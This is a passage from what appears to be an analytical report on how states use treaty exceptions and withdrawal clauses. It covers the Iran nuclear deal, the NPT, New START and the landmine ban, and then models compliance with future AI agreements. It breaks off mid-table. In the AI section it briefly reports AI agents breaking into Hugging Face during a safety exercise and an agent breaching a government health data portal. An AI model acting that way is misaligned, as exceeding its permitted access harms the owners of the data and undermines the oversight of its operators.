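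Australia could therefore use the exception honestly and still make it easier for another state to misuse. The terms of its arrangement will matter more than its intentions. If the agency can confirm that each reactor is still present and sealed, a later applicant will find it harder to ask for weaker checks. If Australia keeps even that information secret, Iran can ask for the same secrecy.

### The remedies in the Iran nuclear deal

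The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

The exceptions in the Iran nuclear deal were remedies for another party's failure to keep its commitments. A government with a complaint could take it to a joint commission and then to foreign ministers. If several weeks of talks failed, it could stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Iran also stated in the text that it would treat new nuclear sanctions as grounds for doing so.

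A government could also trigger a process known as snapback by notifying the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. TRT World's *As snapback sanctions loom, Iran caught between defiance and diplomacy* points out that this left Russia and China unable to shield Iran. Snapback thus removed the obstacle that had protected Syria, but the right to use it would expire in October 2025.

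The United States did not use these remedies when it left in May 2018. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, so a complaint of non-performance would have been hard to support. President Trump objected mainly that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles. He restored American sanctions, and Iran's oil exports collapsed.

Iran kept complying for a year while the European governments tried to preserve some trade. The payment channel they set up completed only one transaction. In May 2019 Iran announced it would reduce its compliance in steps, about 60 days apart, and reverse them if it got the promised economic benefits.

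| Date | What Iran did | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300-kilogram limit and enriched to about 4.5 per cent | US sanctions |
| September 2019 to January 2020 | Used more advanced centrifuges, enriched at its underground Fordow plant and dropped its limit on centrifuge numbers | US sanctions; the last step followed the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 per cent | The killing of a leading nuclear scientist |
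| February 2021 | Stopped applying the additional protocol, which gave inspectors wider access | Continuing US sanctions |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 per cent | Sabotage at its Natanz plant |

Iran's first steps look like a measured use of the remedy. Iran named its grounds, gave notice and let inspections continue, and it could ship out or dilute the extra uranium. The later steps went further than the remedy could justify. Iran had no convincing civilian need for uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. It also could not undo what its engineers learned from the advanced centrifuges.

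The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, claiming that it was still a participant in the deal for this purpose. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the claim because the United States had left the deal, and the Council took no action.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites there on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, according to *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), the Iranian outlet Tabnak's version of an IAEA report.

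Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. They offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. In Cairo on 9 September, Iran signed an agreement on inspections, but the Europeans thought this was not enough, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Iran, Russia and China denied that the sanctions were legally valid. On 20 November, after the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

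Snapback worked as its designers intended, in that no state protecting Iran could block it, but it did not bring Iran back to the deal. The threat had become less useful once the United States had restored its own, harsher sanctions and bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The approaching deadline gave the Europeans a reason to use snapback even if more time for talks might have helped, and afterward they had no comparable penalty left.

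The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. A preliminary agreement in June promised to lift American and UN sanctions, and The National's *IAEA inspections at bombed Iranian nuclear sites key to lifting sanctions* (2026) reported that inspectors expected to return soon, but they did not get back to the bombed sites. *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, an account by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, reports that the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council. The vote itself imposed no sanctions.

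In the quarter before its board met in November 2026, the IAEA's only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the June 2025 strikes. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its nuclear material. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

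Iran said that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat. Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The threat was real, as American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site that same week, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Inspectors could also reveal to an attacker what had survived, which is another example of the transparency–security trade-off. But Iran set no time limit on its refusal and did not say where the uranium was.

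Iran was in effect claiming a wartime exception that its safeguards agreement does not contain. The Cairo agreement, an improvised substitute with special procedures for bombed sites, lasted ten weeks. A clause written in advance might have allowed a short delay in return for a prompt declaration of the material. A government that wanted to hide the uranium would have had no use for such a clause, but its refusal to declare the material would have been easier to judge.

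### Telling sincere use from a pretext

The table applies the signs of good faith to each case. Several entries are judgements that the governments involved would dispute.

| Use | After a stated trigger? | In proportion? | Notice? | Accepted review? | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian transit limits | Yes, partly of its own making | Doubtful | Little | No | No |
| US metal tariffs | No | No | Yes | No | No |
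| Moscow theatre gas | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Yes, used once |
| Australian submarine fuel | None required | Too early to say | Years ahead | In part | Too early to say |
| Iran's steps, 2019–20 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Inspections continued | Offered to |
| Iran's steps from 2021 | In part | No | Yes | Less and less | No |
| European snapback | Yes | Disputed | 30 days | Council vote | Offered a delay |

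Giving notice is a poor guide to whether a state is using an exception to avoid its duties. The United States announced its tariffs, and Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency before it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Whether a state keeps its measures proportionate and accepts review is a better guide, because both require it to give something up.

Rosendorff and Milner's theory fits ordinary trade disputes well, since states used the less burdensome escape clauses more often, but it fits security disputes less well. Iran's early steps resembled the temporary, measured departure that Rosendorff and Milner favour, but Iran could not regain the benefits it lost when the United States left. In their model, the shock happens by chance, whereas the United States caused this one deliberately.

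The opposite view, that states can invoke a self-judging clause without penalty, fits American conduct since 2018. Realists would expect the strongest state to interpret an exception as it liked and to disable the body that might object. This view does not easily explain why governments seldom called their tariffs security measures in the preceding decades, when they could have done so for almost any tariff. Institutionalists would say governments feared that others would copy them, and constructivists would say such claims seemed improper. Both explanations fit the record, but to explain why the restraint failed in 2018, they also need the change of government in Washington, which liberals who focus on domestic politics would point to.

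The best test of whether exceptions preserve agreements would compare states that suffered similar shocks under treaties with and without escape clauses. If the clauses work, states that have them should leave less often and should resume compliance after using them. Trade has enough cases for this comparison, but arms control probably does not. In arms control, internal records would help to show whether officials identified a security need before they chose the measure or sought one afterwards to justify it. In Iran's case, physical evidence may settle part of the question. Iran's claim that it was protecting its sites will look more credible if inspectors return and find all 440 kilograms of enriched uranium where the bombing buried it. If much of it has gone to an undeclared site, Iran's refusal to admit inspectors will look like a cover for moving it.

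## Why states leave agreements and what leaving costs them

Iran shut inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites but did not leave the NPT. A state can lawfully leave a treaty openly if it follows the withdrawal clause, and it then no longer needs to hide what it does or argue over the text. Few states leave, though the number depends on what one counts.

### How often states leave

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. The exits were concentrated in a few treaties, and states had left only 191 of the 5,416 concluded after 1945. But since 1975 a state had left a treaty about once every ten days, far more often than most international lawyers had assumed.

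Many treaty withdrawals matter little. A state may leave a treaty that no longer has any effect, or leave an old version because it has joined the new one. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, found 1,430 withdrawals in the United Nations' treaty records from 1945 to 2010. Only 572 involved one state leaving while others stayed bound, and even these include exits from treaties of little political importance. The state was the first to leave in 222 of the 572, and only nine of those 222 withdrawals concerned security.

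Neither count includes treaties between two states, so the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START are all missing.

Exits from international organisations are rarer still. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) records 387 withdrawals from 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The rate has not risen in recent years, but it may soon. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Only six are formal organisations of the kind in the dataset, but the country had never left more than two of those in a year, according to Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*. The *ExitUS Dataset*, which defines exit more loosely, lists more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew support from an agreement or organisation.

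About 90 per cent of threats to leave an organisation are not carried out, and about half of the states that do leave later return. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that leaving is usually a bargaining move by a government that has failed to get what it wanted as a member. They also find that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members and when their power was declining.

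The finding about declining power seems to conflict with the realist model of the rising state, in which the state gaining strength breaks the deal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas reason that a rising state can wait, because it can demand better terms later, while a declining one has to use its leverage now. Both arguments may be right, because an organisation can change its rules to keep a member, but a state that wants a forbidden weapon may have no use for better terms.

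### Six exits from arms agreements

The best-known recent exits were from four arms agreements. The table lists each government's stated reason beside the cause that best fits the timing, though identifying that cause is a matter of judgement and open to dispute.

| Exit | Stated reason | Notice | Likely main driver | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty, 2002 | Missile threats from hostile states and terrorists | Six months, as required | A new president who wanted missile defences | A new treaty with Russia, and later new Russian weapons |
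| North Korea, NPT, 1993 | Military exercises and biased inspectors | Three months, halted a day early | Fear of what inspectors would find | Talks, then a deal in 1994 |
| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | American hostility | One day | Wish for nuclear weapons | A nuclear test in 2006, then sanctions |
| Russia, New START, suspended 2023 | American support for Ukraine | None | The war in Ukraine | The United States withheld its own data |
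| Baltic states, Finland and Poland, landmine ban, 2025–26 | The threat from Russia | Six months, as required | The same | Criticism, but no sanctions |
| Ukraine, landmine ban, "suspended" 2025 | Russia's invasion | None | The same | Legal objections from other members |

### The ABM Treaty

After a 1974 amendment, the ABM Treaty let each side defend one area with no more than 100 interceptors. When the United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 that it would withdraw, it said that several states and terrorist groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some were also developing long-range missiles, and that it needed defences the treaty prohibited.

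The election of George W. Bush explains the timing of the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty better than the missile threat does. The threat was real, as North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in August 1998. Bill Clinton, who was then president, responded by trying to amend the treaty, and in September 2000 he left the decision on deploying missile defences to his successor. Bush, who had campaigned for missile defence, took office four months later. The threat had hardly changed in the meantime.

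Realists can explain why leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty looked safe for the United States. Russia was poor and had little means of retaliating. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, he and Bush signed a new treaty to cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. That treaty had never entered into force, so renouncing it changed little.

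The United States also complied with the treaty until it left. In October 2001 the Pentagon postponed several tests that might have violated it. The United States gave up little by waiting, because the military had no defence ready to deploy and did not install the first interceptors in Alaska until July 2004.

The American withdrawal may have had a larger consequence later. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and presented them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. Work on the glide vehicle had roots in the 1980s, when the treaty was in force, so Russia might have built at least some of these weapons anyway.

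### North Korea and the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, partly because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors. The treaty forbids weapons but protects peaceful nuclear technology, so it permitted most of what North Korea needed for a bomb. A reactor began running at Yongbyon in 1986, fueled by natural uranium and built with graphite, a type that is good at producing plutonium. North Korea built a plant next to the reactor that could separate the plutonium from used fuel. A member may own both as long as it declares them and accepts inspections.

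North Korea put off signing the required safeguards agreement for years, so inspections did not begin until 1992. It told the inspectors that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

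North Korea then used the three-month notice period to bargain. On 11 June 1993, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended its notice in return for further talks with the United States. A deal in October 1994 froze the Yongbyon plants and put some 8,000 used fuel rods under inspection. In exchange, North Korea was to receive fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. The episode closely fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's account of exit, except that the other side's main concession was benefits outside the treaty.

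The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The United States and its partners stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that only one day of its 1993 notice remained. The treaty does not mention pausing a notice, and many members doubted that the withdrawal was valid, but they never formally decided whether it was. North Korea said at the time that it would use its nuclear plants only to make electricity.

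North Korea began to extract plutonium from its stored fuel rods in 2003, the year it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council expressed concern that year but took no action over the withdrawal. It imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, in response to North Korea's first nuclear test five days earlier.

The notice period did little to protect anyone, since North Korea had completed the slow steps while still a member. Helfer notes that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving a treaty. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed this for the NPT, and encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer withdraws. That right would not have helped much against North Korea, which built the Yongbyon reactor itself.

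### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, though it would stay within those limits. He said the United States was seeking Russia's strategic defeat and helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, and that it was absurd to let American inspectors visit those bases.

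Russia left the agreement only in part. It stopped the inspections and data exchanges, which carried a security risk in wartime, but kept to the limits, which spared it an arms race while it was fighting. The United States responded by withholding its own data and cancelling Russian inspectors' visas, but it also stayed within the limits, which both governments evidently still valued.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's ceilings for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Washington did not accept, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal in which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor.

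Russia and the United States did not agree on a successor during the six months. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington for the lapse. Kommersant later wrote that, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had no arms control treaty, tacit understanding or talks. A few Cold War agreements meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings remained, but they do not limit weapons.

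The American objection concerned China, which is expanding its nuclear forces. Washington does not want to limit its own forces while China remains free to build. On 19 October 2026, President Trump said he was willing to discuss the matter with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China the following month. The Kremlin called for urgent talks but wanted British and French weapons taken into account, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, which cites the Russian outlet RT.

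Realists make a good case that a limit between two states loses its appeal when a third grows strong enough to matter. But the United States could have accepted one more year of limits at little risk, because China would not have caught up in that time.

### The landmine ban

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines. Finland followed in April. All five gave formal notice that summer. The Baltic states' exits took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

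The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention requires a departing state to explain its reasons in full. All five departing states pointed to Russia, which never joined the convention and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Their ministers also promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war.

Warner (2025), a commentator in Geneva, called the withdrawals a bad omen and invoked the principle that states must keep their agreements. His legal argument is mistaken because the five states withdrew under a clause that every member had accepted. His worry about precedent is more serious, because a ban on a weapon is of little use if members leave when they expect to need the weapon.

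Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the mine ban convention. Its government argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines. Norway hosted the conference that adopted the convention, so a constructivist would expect it to be more attached to the ban. A realist can answer that Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, compared with Finland's 1,340, and that Norway has much less to lose by giving up mines.

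Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because if a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention instead, saying that it could not have foreseen such a war when it joined. Several members objected because the convention has no provision for suspension and forbids the use of mines "under any circumstances". Ukraine had a far more obvious military need than Russia did when Russia suspended New START, but its legal position was no better.

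### What other governments do to a state that leaves

Reputation theorists such as Guzman would expect other governments to trust a state less after it abandons an agreement. Schmidt tested this on the 222 first exits. Since every government can see an exit, all of them should become warier of the state if leaving damages its general reputation, but only the remaining partners should react if leaving offends only them.

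Schmidt therefore compared fellow members of the abandoned treaty with similar states outside it. For each state, he counted the treaties it joined each year that already included the departing state. He then subtracted the change in this count among outsiders from the change among members, which removes any trend common to both groups.

After a state left a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with it over the next seven years than outsiders did. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. Outsiders did not change their behaviour. A typical abandoned treaty had about 25 members. Together they made about 29 fewer ratifications of treaties shared with the departing state in seven years than the 368 or so they would otherwise have made.

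This looks more like resentment than a general loss of trust. The drop was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members. The damage also spread to other subjects when the treaty concerned security or economics. A change of leader in the departing state made little difference, which counts against Brewster's suggestion that other governments may blame an administration and forgive its successor.

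In 1966 President de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces and told American troops to leave. President Johnson ordered his officials not to retaliate, but some American and West German officials still pressed France for harsher terms in the talks that followed. Japan and other friendly countries outside NATO said almost nothing, and the Soviet ambassador offered France a treaty. The rate at which France's partners joined treaties with it fell after the withdrawal, but had recovered by 1972, after de Gaulle's death.

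A fall of 8 per cent is small, and the prospect of 29 fewer ratifications will not deter a government that believes its survival is at stake. The 8 per cent is also an average across mostly economic and human rights treaties. With only nine security cases, Schmidt could not estimate a separate effect for arms control. His measure also gives a treaty on customs forms the same weight as one on missiles.

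### What voters do to a leader who leaves

Much of the experimental evidence on broken promises concerns military threats. In a 2007 study, Michael Tomz told some Americans about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about one who threatened to intervene but then stayed out. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group.

Two later studies suggest that leaders who leave treaties can avoid much of the public disapproval. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that voters were more forgiving if the president said that new information had changed his mind. A leader who withdraws under a supreme-interests clause can readily make that defence, because the clause requires the state to name the extraordinary events behind its decision. In 2014 Stephen Chaudoin found that telling people a trade measure would break an agreement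 had little effect on those who already had firm views about trade.

Party loyalty matters a great deal to how the public views an actual withdrawal. *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, published in The Fletcher Forum, reports a 2020 survey of Americans about their country's planned departure from the Open Skies Treaty. Researchers gave everyone a basic description, then randomly assigned them to read nothing more, an argument for leaving (a Pentagon claim that Russia kept violating the treaty), an argument for staying, or both. Averaged across the four groups, 74.5 per cent of Democrats opposed withdrawal and 67.7 per cent of Republicans supported it.

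Leaving an agreement can win votes. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) used four surveys of Americans and found that people were more willing to support an exit presented as serving the national interest. Announcing an exit also affected which candidate they preferred. Many respondents still wanted to stay in organisations they considered flawed. According to *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Arias and Bassan-Nygate, 2026), an announcement mainly sways the leader's own supporters, and public support for cooperation in general persists.

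The liberal argument that voters punish broken promises applies poorly to a president whose party disliked the treaty from the start. Nearly all of these studies also used American respondents, so their results may not show how Finns or Poles would judge a leader who left a treaty because of a threat from a neighbour, though large parliamentary majorities in both countries voted to leave the landmine ban.

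### Do exit clauses help states sign or help them leave?

Helfer argues that exit clauses both help and hinder cooperation. A state will sign more readily, and perhaps accept deeper limits, if it knows it can leave. But its partners will invest less in an agreement that it might soon abandon.

Suppose a treaty is worth 3 to state A in normal times. There is a 20 per cent chance that a new threat will appear, in which case A loses 15 if it is still bound by the treaty. Without an exit clause, A expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 15 = −0.6, so it refuses to sign. If A can leave when the threat appears and lose only 3 during the notice period, it expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, so it signs.

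State B gains 3 if its treaty partner, A, stays in and loses 6 if A leaves. If A leaves only when a serious threat appears, and the chance of that is 20 per cent, B expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and signs. If B thinks A might also leave for lesser reasons, raising the total chance of exit to 40 per cent, B expects −0.6 and refuses. A withdrawal clause therefore makes the treaty possible only if B believes A will leave for serious reasons and not for trivial ones. In this example, B must put the chance of exit below one in three.

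Some evidence suggests that states want exit clauses as insurance. Organisations that decide by majority have them more often than organisations that require unanimity, in which no member can be outvoted. It is harder to show that the clauses cause exits, because negotiators probably write generous ones for treaties they already expect to be fragile. A higher exit rate among those treaties could therefore result from their fragility rather than from the clauses.

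The landmine ban suggests that a strict withdrawal clause can backfire. Its drafters wanted to stop states from leaving during a war, when they are most tempted to use mines. But the clause gives a country that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace, and five countries did. Ukraine, which had not left before it was invaded, claimed a right to suspend the convention, though the treaty gives it no such right. Helfer had warned that if leaving is too hard, states may break a treaty when complying suddenly becomes more burdensome.

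### Threat, cost and stigma

Realism explains the departures from the landmine ban and the end of New START well, because the states that left pointed to a rival's growing and obvious danger. The Baltic states and Poland made their announcement two weeks after the United States had paused military aid to Ukraine, which gave them reason to doubt American protection. Realism explains the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty less well, because that decision followed an election more closely than it followed a threat.

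Institutionalists expect states to delay leaving an agreement when they fear losing the cooperation it brings. North Korea's behavior fits this view, since it reversed its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and stayed for nearly ten more years while membership brought benefits. Russia's choice to keep the New START ceilings after suspending its participation in 2023 fits too. But Schmidt's estimate suggests that states lose little on average by leaving, and the United States lost little at first when it left the ABM Treaty.

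Every departing government gave reasons, as constructivists predict, and even North Korea claimed peaceful intentions. There is less evidence that leaving brings lasting stigma. Only the abandoned partners felt the resentment Schmidt measured, which fits the constructivist account better than it fits a calculated reassessment of risk. Yet the five states that left the landmine ban remain welcome in NATO and the European Union, where most other members still belong to the ban.

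The next decade or two may show whether the norm against landmines has weakened. If the five states left the ban because they feared Russia, they should rejoin once that fear recedes, as about half of the states that leave international organisations do. If they stay out after the danger has passed, the norm has probably weakened. Cabinet papers from Helsinki and Oslo could show whether the two governments disagreed about the military value of mines or only about the stigma.

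The harm a state suffers from leaving an arms treaty is harder to measure because there are so few cases. Researchers could examine whether a departing state's partners demand closer inspection, payment in advance or other tougher terms in its next agreement. They could also repeat the voter experiments in several countries, randomly varying whether the leader gave proper notice, cited a real threat or broke the treaty outright. If voters react the same way to a lawful exit and to a violation, using a withdrawal clause does not protect a leader from disapproval at home.

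## What the three views predict for agreements on advanced AI

The major powers have not signed an agreement that limits advanced AI, so there is not yet one to violate or leave. The three views still predict how states would behave under one, but AI differs from missiles and warships in ways that affect those predictions.

An agreement could limit training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers train models on AI chips, processors built to do many simple calculations at once. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second would do about 8.6 × 10²⁵ in a hundred days. With half as many chips, the same training would take twice as long, so the number of chips a state has limits what it can train in a given time.

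Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that far surpasses people in almost every field. The Trump administration, however, uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so the phrase in an American document may refer only to today's systems.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the American term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's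 *US-China AI hotline*.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry counted an exchange in September as the first session and expected another by the end of November. On 10 November, Bessent said he hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials then held a separate session or left the subject to their leaders.

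The incident channel also lacks detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the two sides to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

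Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Chinese state media quoted Xi making the broader remark that AI should always remain under human control. On the same trip, the two leaders and Putin signed up to a written joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026). The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, so it does not apply to the AI understanding, and the reported wording does not define a major military action.

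None of these arrangements limits how large a model either country may train, how many chips it may own or how fast it may develop new systems. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In November he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but that he would reject rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Bessent said of the AI race that "we must stay ahead". Beijing has asked for coordination against safety risks and wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Neither position commits China to slower development.

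The arrangements are so shallow that both governments will probably comply with them, but their compliance won't show whether they would keep to a limit on AI development.

### How a decisive lead changes the game

At a press conference after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". If leaders believe this, they would be far more tempted to break a limit on AI than states were in the arms control examples.

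In the repeated game, a state complies only if the weight it puts on the next round (δ) is at least (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs of T = 5 for violating alone, R = 3 and P = 1, this threshold is 0.5. If violating alone is worth 20 instead, the threshold rises to 17/19, or about 0.89. A government with δ = 0.9 complies under the original payoffs even if a violation would go unanswered for six years, but under the higher payoff it complies only if that period is no longer than one year.

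The chance that a violation gives a permanent lead matters even more. With T at 20, monitoring cannot keep a state compliant once that chance reaches about 10.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when T was 5. Nobody knows whether AI can give such a lead. A rival might copy the leading system or build its own within months, which would keep T moderate. But governments act on what they believe, so one that wrongly expects a decisive lead has the same reason to cheat as one that is right.

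Three other features of AI make an agreement harder to keep. The first is the pace of change. A state that cheats for a year gets further ahead in AI than it would have by building battleships, so slow detection is more dangerous. A limit on training compute also becomes less useful as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

Unlike battleships, which had little use outside war, AI also has great civilian value, and a general limit would lose some of it. If this lowered the reward for mutual compliance from 3 to 2, the threshold for δ would rise again, to about 0.95.

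Finally, private companies develop most advanced AI, and a government may not know what those companies are doing. In July 2026, according to VOA, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither episode broke an international limit, but a similar accident could break one without any government deciding to cheat.

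The grim trigger strategy works badly when a company can break the limit without its government's knowledge. If there is a 20 per cent chance of this happening each year, and the other side ends the deal after any breach, the chance that the deal lasts five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The managerial school's advice to look first for a lack of capacity seems sensible here, but it also gives a cheating government an obvious excuse.

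### When both sides fear the same disaster

Some dangers from AI could make agreement easier. Bessent has suggested that the dialogue might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Either could harm both countries, no matter which one built the system.

Suppose leaders believe that in any round when either side develops the forbidden system, there is a chance *d* of a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 100. This lowers the average payoff by 100*d* in every outcome except mutual compliance, so violating alone is now worth 20 − 100*d*. The figures in the table are invented and assume that a second developer adds no further risk.

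| Believed chance of disaster (*d*) | Value of violating alone | Lowest δ at which states comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 15 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.37 |
| 17% | 3 | 0 |

When *d* is above 17 per cent, neither side wants to violate while the other complies, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears, but they may still race out of distrust. If B goes ahead anyway, A faces the risk of disaster whatever it does, and its payoff is 1 higher if it builds the system too. With *d* at 18 per cent, A should hold back only if it thinks B at least 50 per cent likely to do the same; at 20 per cent, a 25 per cent chance is enough. If a second developer adds more than one percentage point to the risk, A does best to hold back whatever B does, and no conflict of interest remains.

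However, both governments have to believe in the danger. If A puts the risk at 20 per cent and B puts it at 5, violating alone is still worth 15 to B. In a single round B builds the system, and A, expecting this, builds it as well. Concern for relative gains also raises the level of believed risk needed to deter a violation, because a disaster that hurts both sides equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. In Grieco's formula with k = 1, a lone violator gets 40 − 100*d*, so the believed risk has to reach 37 per cent to remove the temptation.

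Leaders must also think that their own country's development is part of the danger. In November Bessent said that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that sees the danger this way has another reason to race. Bessent had described shared dangers two months earlier, so Washington's position is unclear.

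### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Even when two governments both want a limit, each needs to know whether the other is keeping it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that their ability to find out depends on two features of the technology, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert the civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing may learn about many others, so the trade-off between transparency and security is severe.

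They classified 24 weapons technologies used in the modern era. Several changed over time, which gave 29 cases in four groups.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
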